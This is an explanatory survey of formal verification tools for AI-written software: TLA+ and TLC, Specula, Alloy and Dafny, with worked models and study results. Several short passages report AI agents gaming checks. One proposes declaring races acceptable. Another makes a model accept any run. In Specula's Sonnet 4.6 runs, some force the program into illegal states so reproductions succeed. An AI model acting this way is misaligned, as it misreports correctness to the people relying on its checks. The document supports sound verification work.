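Kan and colleagues had a Claude agent prove matching parts of Iris in Rocq and Lean. It eventually proved every lemma in both, but succeeded at the first attempt on 75.5% of the Rocq lemmas and 90.3% of the Lean ones. The Lean version splits the same material into 72 lemmas instead of 49, and they attribute the difference in success rate to the smaller lemmas. Viennot and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same set of tools in Rocq and Lean. It solved 80% of the problems in Rocq and 33% in Lean, but the Rocq problems came from school competitions and the Lean ones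 from the Putnam, a much harder university competition.

Wu and colleagues used the same theorems for every prover, and the provers' ranking depended on the task. Isabelle was among the easiest targets for translating a theorem's statement but the hardest for translating its proof, where success rates were 1.9% to 3.2%. Unlike current agents, the models had a single attempt and no feedback from the prover. The study covers mathematics and leaves out Agda.

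*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) compares its Isabelle agent only with another Isabelle agent, because a comparison with a Lean agent would also measure differences in languages, libraries and automation. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help readers choose between the provers. Some evidence suggests that training on one prover can help a model with another. *ProofWala* (2025) trained one model on both Lean and Rocq, and it outperformed models trained on either alone.

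### Reasons to choose another prover

The best reason to choose Rocq is the program verification already done in it. Researchers have used Iris to verify parts of Rust's standard library, crash-safe storage systems and hypervisors, which run several operating systems on one machine. AI support no longer seems to be an obstacle. Kan and colleagues removed the proofs from Iris's four core modules and had Claude Opus 4.7 write new ones, with up to 30 retries for each lemma. It proved all 4,257 lemmas, four-fifths of them on the first attempt, and then all 217 lemmas in the Rust verification. People had written the code and the lemma statements, and the AI wrote only the proofs. The original proofs had been public for years, so the model may well have learned from them, although the new proofs mostly look different. Still, because a general coding agent can do this in Rocq, Lean's larger stock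 of specialised AI provers is a weaker reason to choose Lean instead.

Rocq's advantage in libraries is shrinking, too. The Lean port of Iris now covers all of Iris's core except one feature. Mathlib has also made it possible to verify a program that draws random numbers from a normal distribution, which earlier versions of Iris could not do. The proof shows that the program is correct and finishes with probability one, and it needs a theory of integration that the Rocq projects had avoided. Such programs are important in differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics to protect individuals. But some convenient ways of rewriting goals in the Rocq version don't yet work in Lean.

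Isabelle is the natural choice for a team that wants to verify C as the seL4 team did, or that prefers simple types and strong automation to encoding properties in types. AI agents can call Sledgehammer themselves, and Amazon's Automated Reasoning Group has built an Isabelle agent as part of AutoCorrode, its open-source verification framework.

The case for Agda is narrower. It suits people who want a specification they can read, run and reason about as a single program, and who are willing to do without much automation. An AI could make up for some of that, but Agda has attracted far less AI research than the other three, so anyone who chooses it for AI-written code would have to test how well that works themselves.

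## The case for model checkers

When a model checker finds a failure, it reports the steps that lead to it, whereas a stuck proof doesn't show whether the code is wrong or the invariant is too weak. Advocates think model checking suits AI-written software that runs on many threads or machines at once, because such software tends to fail when events happen in an order nobody thought to test.

### A TLA+ model of the ticket shop

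A TLA+ model consists of variables, a formula for the starting state and formulas for the possible steps, called *actions*. This is the original shop, without the lock:

```
EXTENDS Naturals
CONSTANTS Clients, capacity
VARIABLES sold, stage

Init == /\ sold = 0
        /\ stage = [c \in Clients |-> "start"]

Check(c) == /\ stage[c] = "start"
            /\ sold < capacity
            /\ stage' = [stage EXCEPT ![c] = "checked"]
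            /\ UNCHANGED sold

Buy(c) == /\ stage[c] = "checked"
          /\ sold' = sold + 1
          /\ stage' = [stage EXCEPT ![c] = "bought"]

Next == \E c \in Clients : Check(c) \/ Buy(c)

NoOversell == sold <= capacity
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and `\E` means "there is some". A plain variable name stands for the value before a step, and a name with a prime mark stands for the value after it. So `Buy(c)` means that a client who has checked may buy, which adds 1 to `sold`. `Next` lets any client take any step whose conditions hold and sets no order among clients, so the model covers every interleaving. A client who finds no seat stays at "start", so refusals need no action of their own.

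The repaired shop has one more variable, `locked`, which starts as false. `Check` can run only when `locked` is false, and sets it to true. `Buy` sets it back to false.

The model leaves the number of clients and seats open. The user sets them in a separate configuration file before running TLC, here to two clients, A and B, and one seat. The user also has to switch off TLC's deadlock check, which treats any state with no next step as an error, because the shop is supposed to reach such a state when it sells out.

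### How TLC searches the model

*Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes TLC's algorithm. TLC keeps a set of the states it has found and a queue of the states it has yet to explore. Both begin with the starting state.

1. TLC takes the state at the front of the queue and works out every state one step away.
2. It discards any that it has seen before.
3. It checks the property in each new state, notes which state led there, and adds the new state to the back of the queue.
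4. If the property fails, TLC follows its notes back to the start and prints the path. If the queue runs out, the property holds in every reachable state.

Because this *breadth-first* search reaches states in order of their distance from the start, the first failure it finds has the shortest possible trace. Yu and colleagues guarantee this only when TLC runs on a single thread, and the teaching site TLA+ By Example adds that it doesn't hold for every mode or for every liveness failure. To save memory, TLC stores only a 64-bit fingerprint of each state in its set of seen states. If two states shared a fingerprint, TLC would skip one of them, but this is very unlikely.

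With two clients and one seat, the search goes like this:

| Steps from the start | New states in the original shop | New states in the locked shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has checked | Nobody has checked |
| 1 | A has checked; B has checked | A has checked; B has checked |
| 2 | Both have checked; A has bought; B has bought | A has bought; B has bought |
| 3 | A has bought and B has checked; B has bought and A has checked | None |
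| 4 | Both have bought (`sold` = 2) | None |
| Total | 9 | 5 |

TLC normally stops at the first failure, which in the original shop happens to be in the ninth and last state. It then prints the four steps that oversell the seat. In the locked shop, TLC checks all five states and reports no error.

### How the number of states grows

In the original shop with one seat, each client can be at any of three stages regardless of the others, so *n* clients give 3<sup>n</sup> states. The locked shop has only 2*n* + 1 states: the starting state, one for each client that might hold the lock, and one for each client that might have bought the ticket. The number is this small because of both the lock and the single seat, as the last column shows.

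| Clients | Original shop, one seat | Locked shop, one seat | Locked shop, a seat for every client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 21 | 6,144 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 41 | 11,534,336 |

Finding a bug can take much less work than ruling one out. With 20 clients, the original shop still fails after four steps, and only 10,206 of its 3.5 billion states lie within four steps of the start, so TLC would find the failure almost at once. To rule out a bug, TLC must search every reachable state. When the states it has seen no longer fit in memory, it moves them to disk and slows down sharply. *TLC Model Checker* mentions one search that ran for several weeks.

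Other checkers use a solver instead of visiting states one by one. Apalache, a *symbolic* model checker for TLA+, uses the SMT solver Z3. According to Leslie Lamport's *TLA+ Tools* page, it can check safety properties in runs up to a chosen length. It can also check that an invariant is inductive, which covers runs of any length as long as the data structures are finite. CBMC works directly on C code. It copies each loop body a fixed number of times, turns the result into constraints and passes them to a solver. *Loop unwinding* explains that CBMC can determine that a loop over a ten-element array runs ten times, but that the user has to supply a limit for some loops. Kani does the same for Rust by translating it for CBMC, and users can add contracts and loop invariants to get results beyond the limit. These code-level tools need no separate model, but real code has so much detail that a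 whole distributed system is hard to search this way.

### Rare orderings and readable traces

*An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026) argues that as agents write more distributed software, the bugs that matter will be races, lost updates and stale reads, which unit tests and type systems miss. The post describes a tool that was given recorded runs of a small program built on etcd, a widely used data store, but no properties to check. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tool wrote a TLA+ model, proposed an invariant and found a counterexample. The failure matched an unfixed bug reported in April 2026, after Claude's training data ended. Because people wrote etcd, the experiment shows that AI can find such bugs but doesn't show how often AI introduces them.

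Such a bug can do a lot of damage. In October 2025 a race in Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), set off an outage in its northern Virginia region that lasted nearly a day. A planner program issued numbered plans for the region's address records, and worker programs applied them. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) reconstructs the failure:

1. The first worker picks up a plan and stalls.
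2. The second worker applies newer plans.
3. The first worker wakes up and overwrites the newest plan with its old one.
4. The second worker cleans up and deletes the old plan as out of date, although it is now the plan in use.

The blogger had ChatGPT translate this model from another modelling language. The translation treated each worker's job as a single step, so the race could not occur. The race appeared only after the blogger split the job into three steps. This mistake is a risk whenever an AI writes the model.

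Engineers can also use a trace to see what to fix. Tim Rath, an Amazon engineer, wrote in a comment on James Hamilton's *Challenges in Designing at Scale* that TLC's traces made very subtle bugs easy to understand, and that the ones he found were easy to repair. An AI agent can use a trace too, for instance by turning it into a test that fails until the bug is gone. But the newsletter *Computer Things* reports that when TLC found a race, the agent often proposed declaring races acceptable instead of removing the race. As with proofs, somebody has to stop the agent from changing the requirement.

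### Amazon's experience

AWS engineers have used TLA+ since 2011. In *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), they explain that some of their most dangerous bugs were in the design. The code followed the design correctly, but the design mishandled some rare combination of events. People are bad at judging how rare such combinations are in a service that handles over a million requests a second. A designer can check a TLA+ model before anyone writes the code, and advocates of TLA+ at Amazon won over colleagues by calling it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code".

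Their best-known example is DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of its data in several data centres. Rath, who designed its replication system, had already written informal proofs, simulated network faults and stress-tested the system on real hardware. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a model in a couple of weeks. TLC, running on ten machines, found a bug that could lose data and that design review, code review and testing had all missed. The shortest trace leading to the bug had 35 steps.

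Another engineer modelled an algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. TLC found the bug in seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a fix, so the engineer added it to the model, and TLC showed that the bug could still occur by a different route. This is a good argument for checking AI-written fixes the same way, since a fix that blocks one route to a bug may leave others open.

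An earlier version of the paper, Newcombe, Rath and colleagues' *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (2014), lists results for six components, whose models ranged from 102 to 939 lines. TLC found ten bugs in the original designs and more in proposed fixes and optimisations. It missed a liveness bug in one component because the engineers had checked only safety properties there.

These are the engineers' own reports, and they had no comparison group. Their claim that no other method would have found the bugs is a judgement, though a believable one for DynamoDB. They acknowledge that they "do not know" whether the code implements the checked design. They also had no way to model a service that slows down, then slows down further under a flood of repeated requests from clients that have timed out.

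The 2015 paper may have overstated how easy TLA+ is to learn. It reports that engineers at every level got useful results within two to three weeks. A decade later, Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* acknowledges that many engineers struggled with TLA+ because it looks more like mathematics than programming. Amazon now also uses P, a language in which engineers describe a system as state machines that send each other messages. The team that redesigned the S3 storage service to guarantee up-to-date reads used P to remove several design bugs early. Engineers also modelled the Aurora database's commit protocol in P and TLA+, and found a way to cut its network round trips from 2 to 1.5 without losing safety.

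### How Specula turns code into a model

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, July 2026) tries to take the human expert out of the process. Specula is a set of instructions and tools for coding agents, mainly Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. The agent reads an existing codebase, writes TLA+ models of it, runs TLC and tries to reproduce each failure in the real program.

Simply asking an AI for a model doesn't work well. In an article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, the team describes asking Claude to model etcd's version of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a log identical on several machines. The model looked polished, but it closely resembled the one in the original Raft paper and had little to do with etcd's code.

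Specula's agents start by looking for invariants in code, comments, tests, bug reports and the project's history, and must cite evidence for each one. This evidence matters because real systems sometimes depart from the textbook on purpose. Standard Raft treats an entry as committed only after most machines have stored it durably. MongoDB can be configured to wait only until most machines have the entry in memory, which is faster. Specula found this change in MongoDB's history and wrote a weaker invariant to match.

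The invariants determine how much detail goes into the model. For Papaya, a hash table that many threads can use at once, the agents modelled the contents of each slot because one invariant required that no entry be lost. They left out the hash function, since no invariant depended on it. From this reference model, Specula derives smaller models for particular scenarios. To look for stale reads in etcd, for example, it switched off crashes and compressed leader election into a single step. This keeps the search small, and a failure in a smaller model should also be a failure in the reference model.

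Next, Specula checks the model against the code through *trace validation*, which tests whether the model allows recorded runs of the real program. Agents add logging to the program, run it and have TLC replay the logs. If the model rejects a run, they repair the model. An agent can cheat by making the model so permissive that it accepts anything. In a model of the Kudu database, one repair let a machine overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. Every recorded run then passed, but a delayed message could now erase a committed entry in the model. Specula caught the mistake because it also checks repaired models against the protocol's invariants.

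When TLC finds a violation, an agent writes a test that forces the real program through the same steps. It first tries ordinary client requests, then adds pauses between them, then sets up conditions such as those left by a crash, and finally inserts pauses into the program itself. The agent must not introduce an illegal state or change the program's logic. If the steps turn out to be impossible in the real code, the agent repairs the model.

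### What Specula found

Cheng and colleagues ran Specula on 36 distributed and 12 concurrent systems, including MongoDB, etcd and the threading library of the GCC compiler. It found 249 bugs, of which 207 were new and 42 were known but unfixed. The team reported 89 of them. Developers have confirmed 68 and fixed 24. People presumably wrote most of this code, so the study shows what AI can do as a checker but doesn't measure how often AI-written systems fail.

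One bug had been in GCC's library since 2021. Threads sleep at certain points until the others catch up, and the library had two ways to wake them. One of these failed to record that work was waiting, so the thread could go back to sleep and leave the whole program stuck. A GCC developer confirmed the bug. The run took six hours of computing and an hour and a half of human review.

TLC found 200 of the 249 bugs, and the agents noticed the others while reading and modelling the code. Breadth-first search found 187 of the 200, with a median trace of nine steps, and random simulation found the other 13. So most of these bugs were fairly close to the starting state once the model was small enough, though they can still be hard to trigger in ordinary testing.

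The paper reports no false positives because Specula reproduced each reported bug in the real code. Reproduction is strong evidence that the behaviour is possible, but the behaviour is a bug only if the invariant is right, and an agent inferred the invariant. The developers' confirmations are better evidence, but they cover about a quarter of the reported bugs.

### Costs, comparisons and failures

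Checking a system took 1.4 to 9.9 hours (median 3.7) and cost $19 to $168 (median $57). Members of the team had previously spent months writing such models by hand. The cost depended more on complexity than on the amount of code. For one module of CometBFT, a blockchain engine, TLC had to visit 393 million distinct states.

The team compared Specula with two simpler set-ups on five systems, using the same prompts and the same AI model:

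| | Bugs found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Code with the official TLA+ tools | 3 | 2 |
| Specula | 62 | 0 |

Access to TLC evidently wasn't enough, since the simpler agents had it but still left important behaviour out of their models and checked fewer properties. Specula also spent between 5 and 37 times as much as Claude Code alone, so some of the gap may come from the extra spending rather than the method. The team didn't rerun Specula with individual parts removed, so it's hard to tell which parts matter most.

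Agents had to repair the model for all 48 systems, the invariants for 36 and the added logging for 33. Of the violations that reached the reproduction stage, 47.5% were real bugs and 48.8% were false alarms caused by mistakes in the model or the invariants. The reproduction step is important because it filters out these false alarms.

The hardest repair concerned SONiC, an operating system for network switches. An agent decided that a link's two gateways must never both be on standby. TLC then found a series of legitimate situations in which both are, and the agent needed four revisions to get the invariant right. The risk in such a loop is that an agent might explain away a real bug by weakening the invariant. Specula requires evidence for each revision, but an agent judges that evidence.

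Specula did much worse with weaker AI models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it found 10 of the 62 bugs, at about $59 each instead of $16. Thirty-nine false bugs reached the reproduction stage. Sonnet correctly rejected 33 of them, but for the other six it broke the rules by forcing the running program into an illegal state so that the reproduction would succeed. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Specula often stopped early and found nothing.

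The runs with Haiku produced clean reports on five systems that contained at least 62 bugs between them, so a clean run is weak evidence that a system is correct. The stronger language model must miss bugs as well, and nobody knows how many. An agent may overlook an invariant, or the formal model may differ from the code in ways that no recorded run reveals. Small models deliberately leave out behaviour, so a search with crashes switched off cannot find a bug that needs a crash. Many searches run out of time before they finish. Cheng and colleagues accept that Specula offers no formal guarantee and can leave bugs undetected.

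### Whether cheap proofs make search obsolete

Some doubts about model checking come from inside the TLA+ community. *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026), a blog post by a developer of TLA+ tools, describes model checking's old tradeoff as perhaps 80% of the confidence of a proof for 20% of the effort. It argues that this tradeoff may no longer hold, because automated proving improved so much in the summer of 2026 that a team can now pay for a decent chance of a complete proof. Checkers like TLC also handle large models poorly, and chip designers switched to symbolic methods long ago. The post attributes TLC's survival to breadth-first search, which any engineer can understand, but predicts that this won't be enough to keep TLC relevant.

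According to the post, testing real programs against models is more promising, but connecting the two takes a great deal of work. Specula weakens that objection because its agents added the logging and compared the runs themselves, though they often needed more than one attempt. The post favors deterministic simulation, which runs the real program with its timing fully controlled so that testers can replay any failure exactly.

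Cheap proofs also don't help much while the design is still wrong. The original ticket shop can't be proved correct at any price, whereas TLC finds the error after nine states and shows the four steps that lead to it. So it makes sense to run a model checker first, even for a team that plans to pay for a proof. Once the model checker finds no more errors, a proof that covers any number of clients is more useful than another search with a few more clients.

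## The case for Alloy and small relational models

The ticket shop fails because two steps happen in the wrong order, but many designs fail because of how things are connected, such as who has shared a file with whom. Alloy suits these designs. Its advocates add that people can still review a one-page model when an AI has written everything else.

### A file-sharing service

Suppose an AI agent designs a service for sharing a single file. The owner can share it with anyone, people who have access can share it further, and anyone can withdraw a share they made. In Alloy, the design looks like this:

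```
sig User {
  var shares: set User
}
one sig Owner extends User {}

fun hasAccess: set User { Owner + User.shares }

pred share[u, v: User] {
  u in hasAccess
  u != v
  shares' = shares + u->v
}

pred revoke[u, v: User] {
  u->v in shares
  shares' = shares - u->v
}

fact Behaviour {
  no shares
  always (
    (some u, v: User | share[u, v] or revoke[u, v])
    or shares' = shares
  )
}

assert TracesToOwner {
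  always (hasAccess in Owner.*shares)
}

run { eventually some shares } for 3
check TracesToOwner for 3
```

A *signature* (`sig`) declares a set, here the set of users. `Owner` is a subset with exactly one member. A *field* declares a relation, which is a table. Each row of `shares` pairs a user with someone that user has given access to. The dot follows a relation once, so `User.shares` is everyone who has received access. The star follows it zero or more times, so `Owner.*shares` is the owner plus everyone reachable from the owner through shares, directly or through other people.

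A *predicate* (`pred`) is a named condition that may or may not hold. The two predicates here describe the possible steps, with prime marks as in TLA+. A *fact* is a condition that Alloy assumes. The fact here is that there are no shares at the start and that every step adds a share, withdraws one or changes nothing. An *assertion* is a condition that the designer expects to follow from the facts. The assertion here is that everyone with access can trace it back to the owner.

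The `run` command searches for an *instance*, a concrete example that satisfies the facts and any extra condition. The `check` command searches for a counterexample to an assertion. Here `for 3` sets the scope to at most three users.

The check fails. Apart from the names, this is the shortest counterexample:

| Step | Shares | Who has access | Who can trace it to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Owner | Owner |
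| Owner shares with A | Owner→A | Owner, A | Owner, A |
| A shares with B | Owner→A, A→B | Owner, A, B | Owner, A, B |
| Owner withdraws A's access | A→B | Owner, B | Owner |

B still has access through a share from A, who no longer has any. An agent might fix this by deleting a person's shares as soon as nobody shares with that person. This sounds right, but the check would then find another counterexample, in which B shares the file back with A before the owner withdraws A's access. A and B each still have a share from the other, so both keep their access. A fix that works is to delete every share whose maker can no longer be traced to the owner:

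```
pred revoke[u, v: User] {
  u->v in shares
  let kept = shares - u->v |
    shares' = (Owner.*kept) <: kept
}
```

The operator `<:` keeps only the rows of `kept` that begin with a user in the set on its left.

### From relations to true and false

TLC visits states one at a time. Alloy's analyser instead turns the question into a formula over true-or-false variables and passes it to a SAT (Boolean satisfiability) solver. With three users, `shares` becomes nine such variables at each moment, one for every possible pair.

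Call the users O, A and B, and let AB mean that A has shared with B. Since nobody can share with themselves, B has access if

> OB or AB

and can trace that access to the owner if

> OB or (OA and AB)

A counterexample to the assertion for B must make the first formula true and the second false. The only values that do this are AB true and OA and OB false, as in the last row of the table. Other formulas link each moment to the next, so the solver must also find legal steps that lead to those values.

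*Alloy* (Jackson, 2019) explains why the analyser uses a SAT solver instead of trying every case. One relation over five objects has 25 possible pairs and so 2<sup>25</sup> possible values. A small design with five such relations has about 10<sup>37</sup> states, too many to check one by one. A SAT solver can usually find a solution, or show that none exists, after examining a tiny part of that space. The analyser also skips cases that differ only in the objects' names.

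This is an advantage when a system has to work from any starting arrangement, as many network protocols do. For example, eight users could have shared a file with one another in 2<sup>56</sup> (about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ways, and a checker like TLC would have to start from each one.

Jackson describes several uses of Alloy on human-designed systems. Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford modelled five web security mechanisms, using a shared library of 2,000 lines and another 20 to 214 lines for each mechanism. They confirmed two known vulnerabilities and discovered three new ones, and the analyser found every bug within two minutes. Pamela Zave modelled Chord, a widely cited protocol for finding data in a peer-to-peer network, and showed that it was incorrect, although its designers had presented its simplicity as a reason to trust it. She also produced a version that works.

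### Behaviour over time in Alloy 6

Older versions of Alloy had no built-in support for time, so users had to add states to their models by hand. Alloy 6 introduced `var` for things that change, the prime mark, and temporal operators such as `always` and `eventually`. An instance is now a *trace*, an infinite sequence of states that the analyser stores as a finite sequence with a loop at the end. Users can therefore check liveness properties as well as safety properties.

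By default, the analyser considers traces of up to ten steps, counting the one that closes the loop. According to AlloyTools' *Alloy 6*, an external model checker, NuSMV or nuXmv, can remove this limit. The scope still limits the number of users in the model and keeps the number of states finite, so in theory the search must finish, but it may take very long or run out of memory. According to the announcement *Alloy 6.2.0 released!*, the latest release, from January 2025, has a command-line interface. This makes it easier for an agent to run the analyser itself.

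In Alloy, the ticket shop needs no counting:

```
sig Seat { var buyers: set Client }
sig Client { var found: lone Seat }

assert NoDoubleSale {
  always (all s: Seat | lone s.buyers)
}
```

The word `lone` means "at most one". A client first finds a seat with no buyer and records it in `found`, then buys it in a separate step. With two clients and one seat, the analyser reports the four-step failure in which both clients find the seat and then both buy it. The lock is a rule that a client may look for a seat only while `found` is empty for every client. TLA+ suits this problem at least as well, because the difficulty lies entirely in the order of the steps.

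### Jackson's argument for partial models

Jackson set out the case for this style in 1996, together with the computer scientist Jeannette Wing. Jackson and Wing, in *Lightweight formal methods*, argue that traditional formal methods spread their benefits thin by trying to formalise everything. For everyday software, they think the realistic aim is to catch serious design errors early. They therefore recommend being partial on purpose:

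- The language should leave out features that tools cannot analyse.
- The model should cover only the details that justify the cost, and its writer should know in advance which risks it addresses.
- The analysis should give up the ability to find proofs if it can then detect errors more reliably, since most specifications contain errors.

Large systems need several partial models, and Jackson and Wing admit that nobody understood well how to combine them.

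One objection to Alloy is that a search without a proof is just testing. Its proponents reply that testing's inability to show the absence of bugs is a smaller problem than the fact "that it fails to show their presence", because it samples so few cases. This answers the objection for someone looking for bugs, but not for someone who needs a guarantee.

AI has weakened the economic part of Jackson and Wing's argument. They estimated that a proof usually cost ten times as much as the specification, and the specification alone was often too expensive. AI reduces both costs. But their other premise, that most designs are wrong at first, seems just as true of designs written by AI.

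Jackson also stresses immediate feedback. In the preface to *Software Abstractions*, he calls working with the analyser "at once thrilling and humiliating", because it shows examples straight away and they keep revealing mistakes. An Alloy model with no constraints allows everything, so early examples are often absurd in ways that point to a missing constraint. In Jackson's model of browser security, an early counterexample contained a web request embedded in the response to that same request. Deleting the line `u != v` from the file-sharing model produces an example in which a user keeps access by sharing the file with himself. Someone then has to find out whether this is a gap in the model or a real hole in the service.

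Jackson admits that Alloy's developers underestimated the value of such examples. He now thinks people overrate checking properties as a way to prevent failures, because designs usually fail when nobody thought of the right requirement.

This is the best reason to show a small model to someone reviewing an AI's design. The reviewer of the sharing service can read one page, look at the counterexample and decide whether B should still have access. Discovering that question by reading thousands of lines of code would take longer. Some companies might want B to keep access, for instance so that a project continues after a manager leaves.

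It is less certain that reviewers can read the page. In *A field report of using Alloy with agent-based development* (2026), an engineer describes teams whose agents write all the specifications for large distributed systems, including the Alloy models. The engineer says, without giving figures, that adding Alloy uncovered defects in the specifications but did not measurably improve code generation. The engineer can usually teach junior colleagues the basics in a day, but another forum member struggled to read models without a good explanation and concluded that the models convey intent "mostly to agents". A reviewer probably needs the analyser's diagrams and some plain English next to the model.

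### Experiments on AI writing and repairing Alloy

AI models have had far less Alloy to learn from than Python or Java. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how much this mattered in *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Writing Alloy Formulas*. They described 11 standard properties of graphs and relations in English, such as "no element is related to itself", and asked two models for 20 different Alloy formulas for each. The analyser compared every formula with a correct one. OpenAI's o3-mini got 107 of 220 right, and DeepSeek R1 got 158. About half of the failures were syntax errors.

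A designer ordinarily needs only one correct formula, so the task was harder than ordinary use in that respect, and both models produced at least one for every property. But the properties appear in textbooks, which made the task easier because the models may have memorised some answers. The comparison covered only sets of up to three elements, so a formula that fails on larger sets could have passed.

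Repairing a faulty model is closer to what agents do in practice. For *Towards More Dependable Specifications* (2025), Hasan, Alhanahnah and colleagues collected 1,974 faulty human-written Alloy specifications, most of them submissions to a teaching website. They compared GPT-4 with four traditional repair tools, which search through possible edits. They counted a repair as successful if every command in the file gave the same result as in a correct version.

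| Method | Specifications repaired |
|---|---|
| ATR, the best traditional tool | 1,308 |
| GPT-4, one attempt with the best prompt | 517 |
| GPT-4, several attempts, told only whether each one worked | 1,372 |
| GPT-4, several attempts, given a summary of the analyser's results | 1,319 |
| GPT-4, several attempts, given advice written by another AI agent | 1,264 |

Trying again helped GPT-4 much more than detailed feedback did. This is some evidence against de Moura's claim that an AI cannot learn from a bare pass or fail, although the more detailed feedback produced better results on the smaller of the two test sets, which had 38 specifications.

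Hasan and colleagues report that "hybrid" approaches repaired up to 85% of specifications. They calculated this by counting the 1,677 specifications that either ATR or GPT-4 had repaired separately, and did not build a combined tool. The two methods therefore succeed on different problems, but a user with two conflicting repairs would still have to work out which one to trust.

Both experiments used AI models that are now well out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated them with the models of late 2026. The November review *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) still warns against relying on language models to repair Alloy, but its warning comes from an earlier experiment with single prompts, an approach Hasan and colleagues also found to be weak. However, *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* examines a flawed AI-written Alloy model on GitHub, so access to a newer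 language model doesn't guarantee a good result.

In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) asked GPT-5 to write test cases for 43 requirements in four small teaching models. For each requirement, they asked for three situations that satisfy it and three that violate it. When the prompt included worked examples, 96% of the 258 situations were valid. Without the examples, 46% were valid, mainly because of syntax errors. They then used sets with five situations of each kind to test thousands of incorrect student-written specifications. On average, the sets missed 6.4% of the incorrect specifications for a requirement.

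This may be a better use of AI than having it write the whole model, because somebody who knows the business but not Alloy can confirm whether a situation should be allowed. That person is still needed because AI can misread a requirement. For example, one requirement was that a professor cannot teach colleagues, meaning people who teach the same course. GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors in each of three runs, and many students made the same mistake.

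### What Alloy cannot do

Lean, Rocq, Agda and Isabelle can all turn a verified definition into running code. An Alloy model is not a program, so the user has to write the software separately or have an AI write it.

Alloy is also weak at arithmetic. The analyser represents numbers as strings of bits, and Jackson warns that this scales too poorly for heavily numerical work. The ticket shop model can avoid the problem by representing seats as objects, but this would not work for interest payments or exchange rates. Long runs are also difficult to check. The bug that TLC found in DynamoDB took 35 steps to reach, so Alloy would have missed it at its default limit of ten, and raising the limit makes the search harder.

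Finally, Alloy has no built-in connection to code, though researchers have added one for particular languages. Greg Dennis's tool Forge translates annotated Java methods into Alloy's logic and searches for a run that breaks the specification. Forge found several functions in a Dutch electronic voting system that did not meet their specifications, even though others had already analysed the system with a theorem prover.

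An AI can also write tests from an Alloy model. *LLM2Alloy* (Rashid and Malik, 2026) tried this on Flipper, a human-written library for switching software features on and off. Flipper's documentation says that every feature has a unique name. GPT-4o translated the documentation into Alloy and then wrote tests from the Alloy. In all three runs, a test showed that Flipper accepts duplicate names. When GPT-4o wrote tests directly from the documentation, it produced 37 in each run, and none of them used a duplicate name.

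GPT-4o also missed the bug when it wrote the Alloy model from Flipper's code. It made uniqueness a fact, which Alloy assumes, instead of a predicate to check, so no test covered it. An agent that models its own code could miss bugs in the same way. Rashid and Malik never ran the Alloy analyser, so the benefit came from stating the rules precisely, and another formal language might have worked as well. Their study covered two libraries and found only one bug.

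## Solver-based verifiers and tools that combine search with proof

Developers do not always have to choose between proof and search. A solver-based verifier proves a property for every input, as an interactive prover does, but an SMT solver does most of the proving. Other tools can both search a model for counterexamples and prove theorems about it. *Lessons from Building an Auto-Active Verifier in Lean* (Pîrlea, Gladshtein and colleagues, 2026) half-jokingly proposes a law that every verifier grows until it includes a shoddy copy of half an interactive theorem prover. There are signs of this in Dafny, for which researchers have designed an interactive mode (*The Design of an Interactive Proof Mode for Dafny*, 2025), and in Quint, which recently added a check for inductive invariants.

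### One loop in Dafny

Dafny is a programming language designed for verification. Verus checks annotated Rust, and SPARK is a version of the language Ada that supports proof. All three work in much the same way. Suppose the ticket shop sells seats to a group by adding them one at a time:

```
method SellGroup(sold: nat, capacity: nat, group: nat)
    returns (total: nat)
  requires sold + group <= capacity
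  ensures total == sold + group
  ensures total <= capacity
{
  total := sold;
  var i := 0;
  while i < group
    invariant i <= group
    invariant total == sold + i
  {
    total := total + 1;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the *precondition*, which must hold before the method runs. The `ensures` lines are the *postconditions*, which must hold afterwards. The `invariant` lines give the *loop invariant*, which must hold before the first pass through the loop and after every pass. A programmer or an AI writes these lines, and Dafny generates the formulas:

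| Point in the code | What the solver may assume | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | `i = 0`, `total = sold` | `i ≤ group` and `total = sold + i` |
| One pass | `i ≤ group`, `total = sold + i`, `i < group` | `i + 1 ≤ group` and `total + 1 = sold + (i + 1)` |
| After the loop | `i ≤ group`, `total = sold + i`, `i ≥ group`, `sold + group ≤ capacity` | `total = sold + group` and `total ≤ capacity` |

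For each row, the solver looks for numbers that make the assumptions true and the conclusion false. No such numbers exist, so Dafny accepts the method for groups of any size.

If the programmer leaves out `i <= group`, the last row fails. The solver can choose one seat, a group of one and no earlier sales, then set both `i` and `total` to 2. The loop never reaches those values, but the invariant is the solver's only information about earlier passes. As with a stuck goal in Lean, correct code fails verification because its invariant is too weak.

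Verus would also have to prove that `total + 1` fits in a fixed-width integer. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean, describes such low-level requirements as a major difference between Verus and Dafny. The proof above assumes the method runs alone, so it would not reveal the race between two clients.

### Why the solver sometimes needs help

Larger programs produce formulas about sets, sequences and other structures. Many of these formulas contain facts of the form "for every x", and the solver has to choose which values of x to try, so it can easily miss an obvious step. For example, a Dafny user who wants to compare the size of a set with the size of a subset may have to state that removing the set's members from the subset leaves nothing. *Dissect-and-Restore* (2025) explains that Dafny translates the program into low-level formulas, which no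 longer give the solver the original concept of a set.

The usual remedy is to add an assertion, an intermediate fact that Dafny proves first and can then use. Pîrlea and colleagues say that users often have to guess which assertion will help because they cannot see what the solver is doing. An AI agent also has to guess, but it can try many more assertions than a person can.

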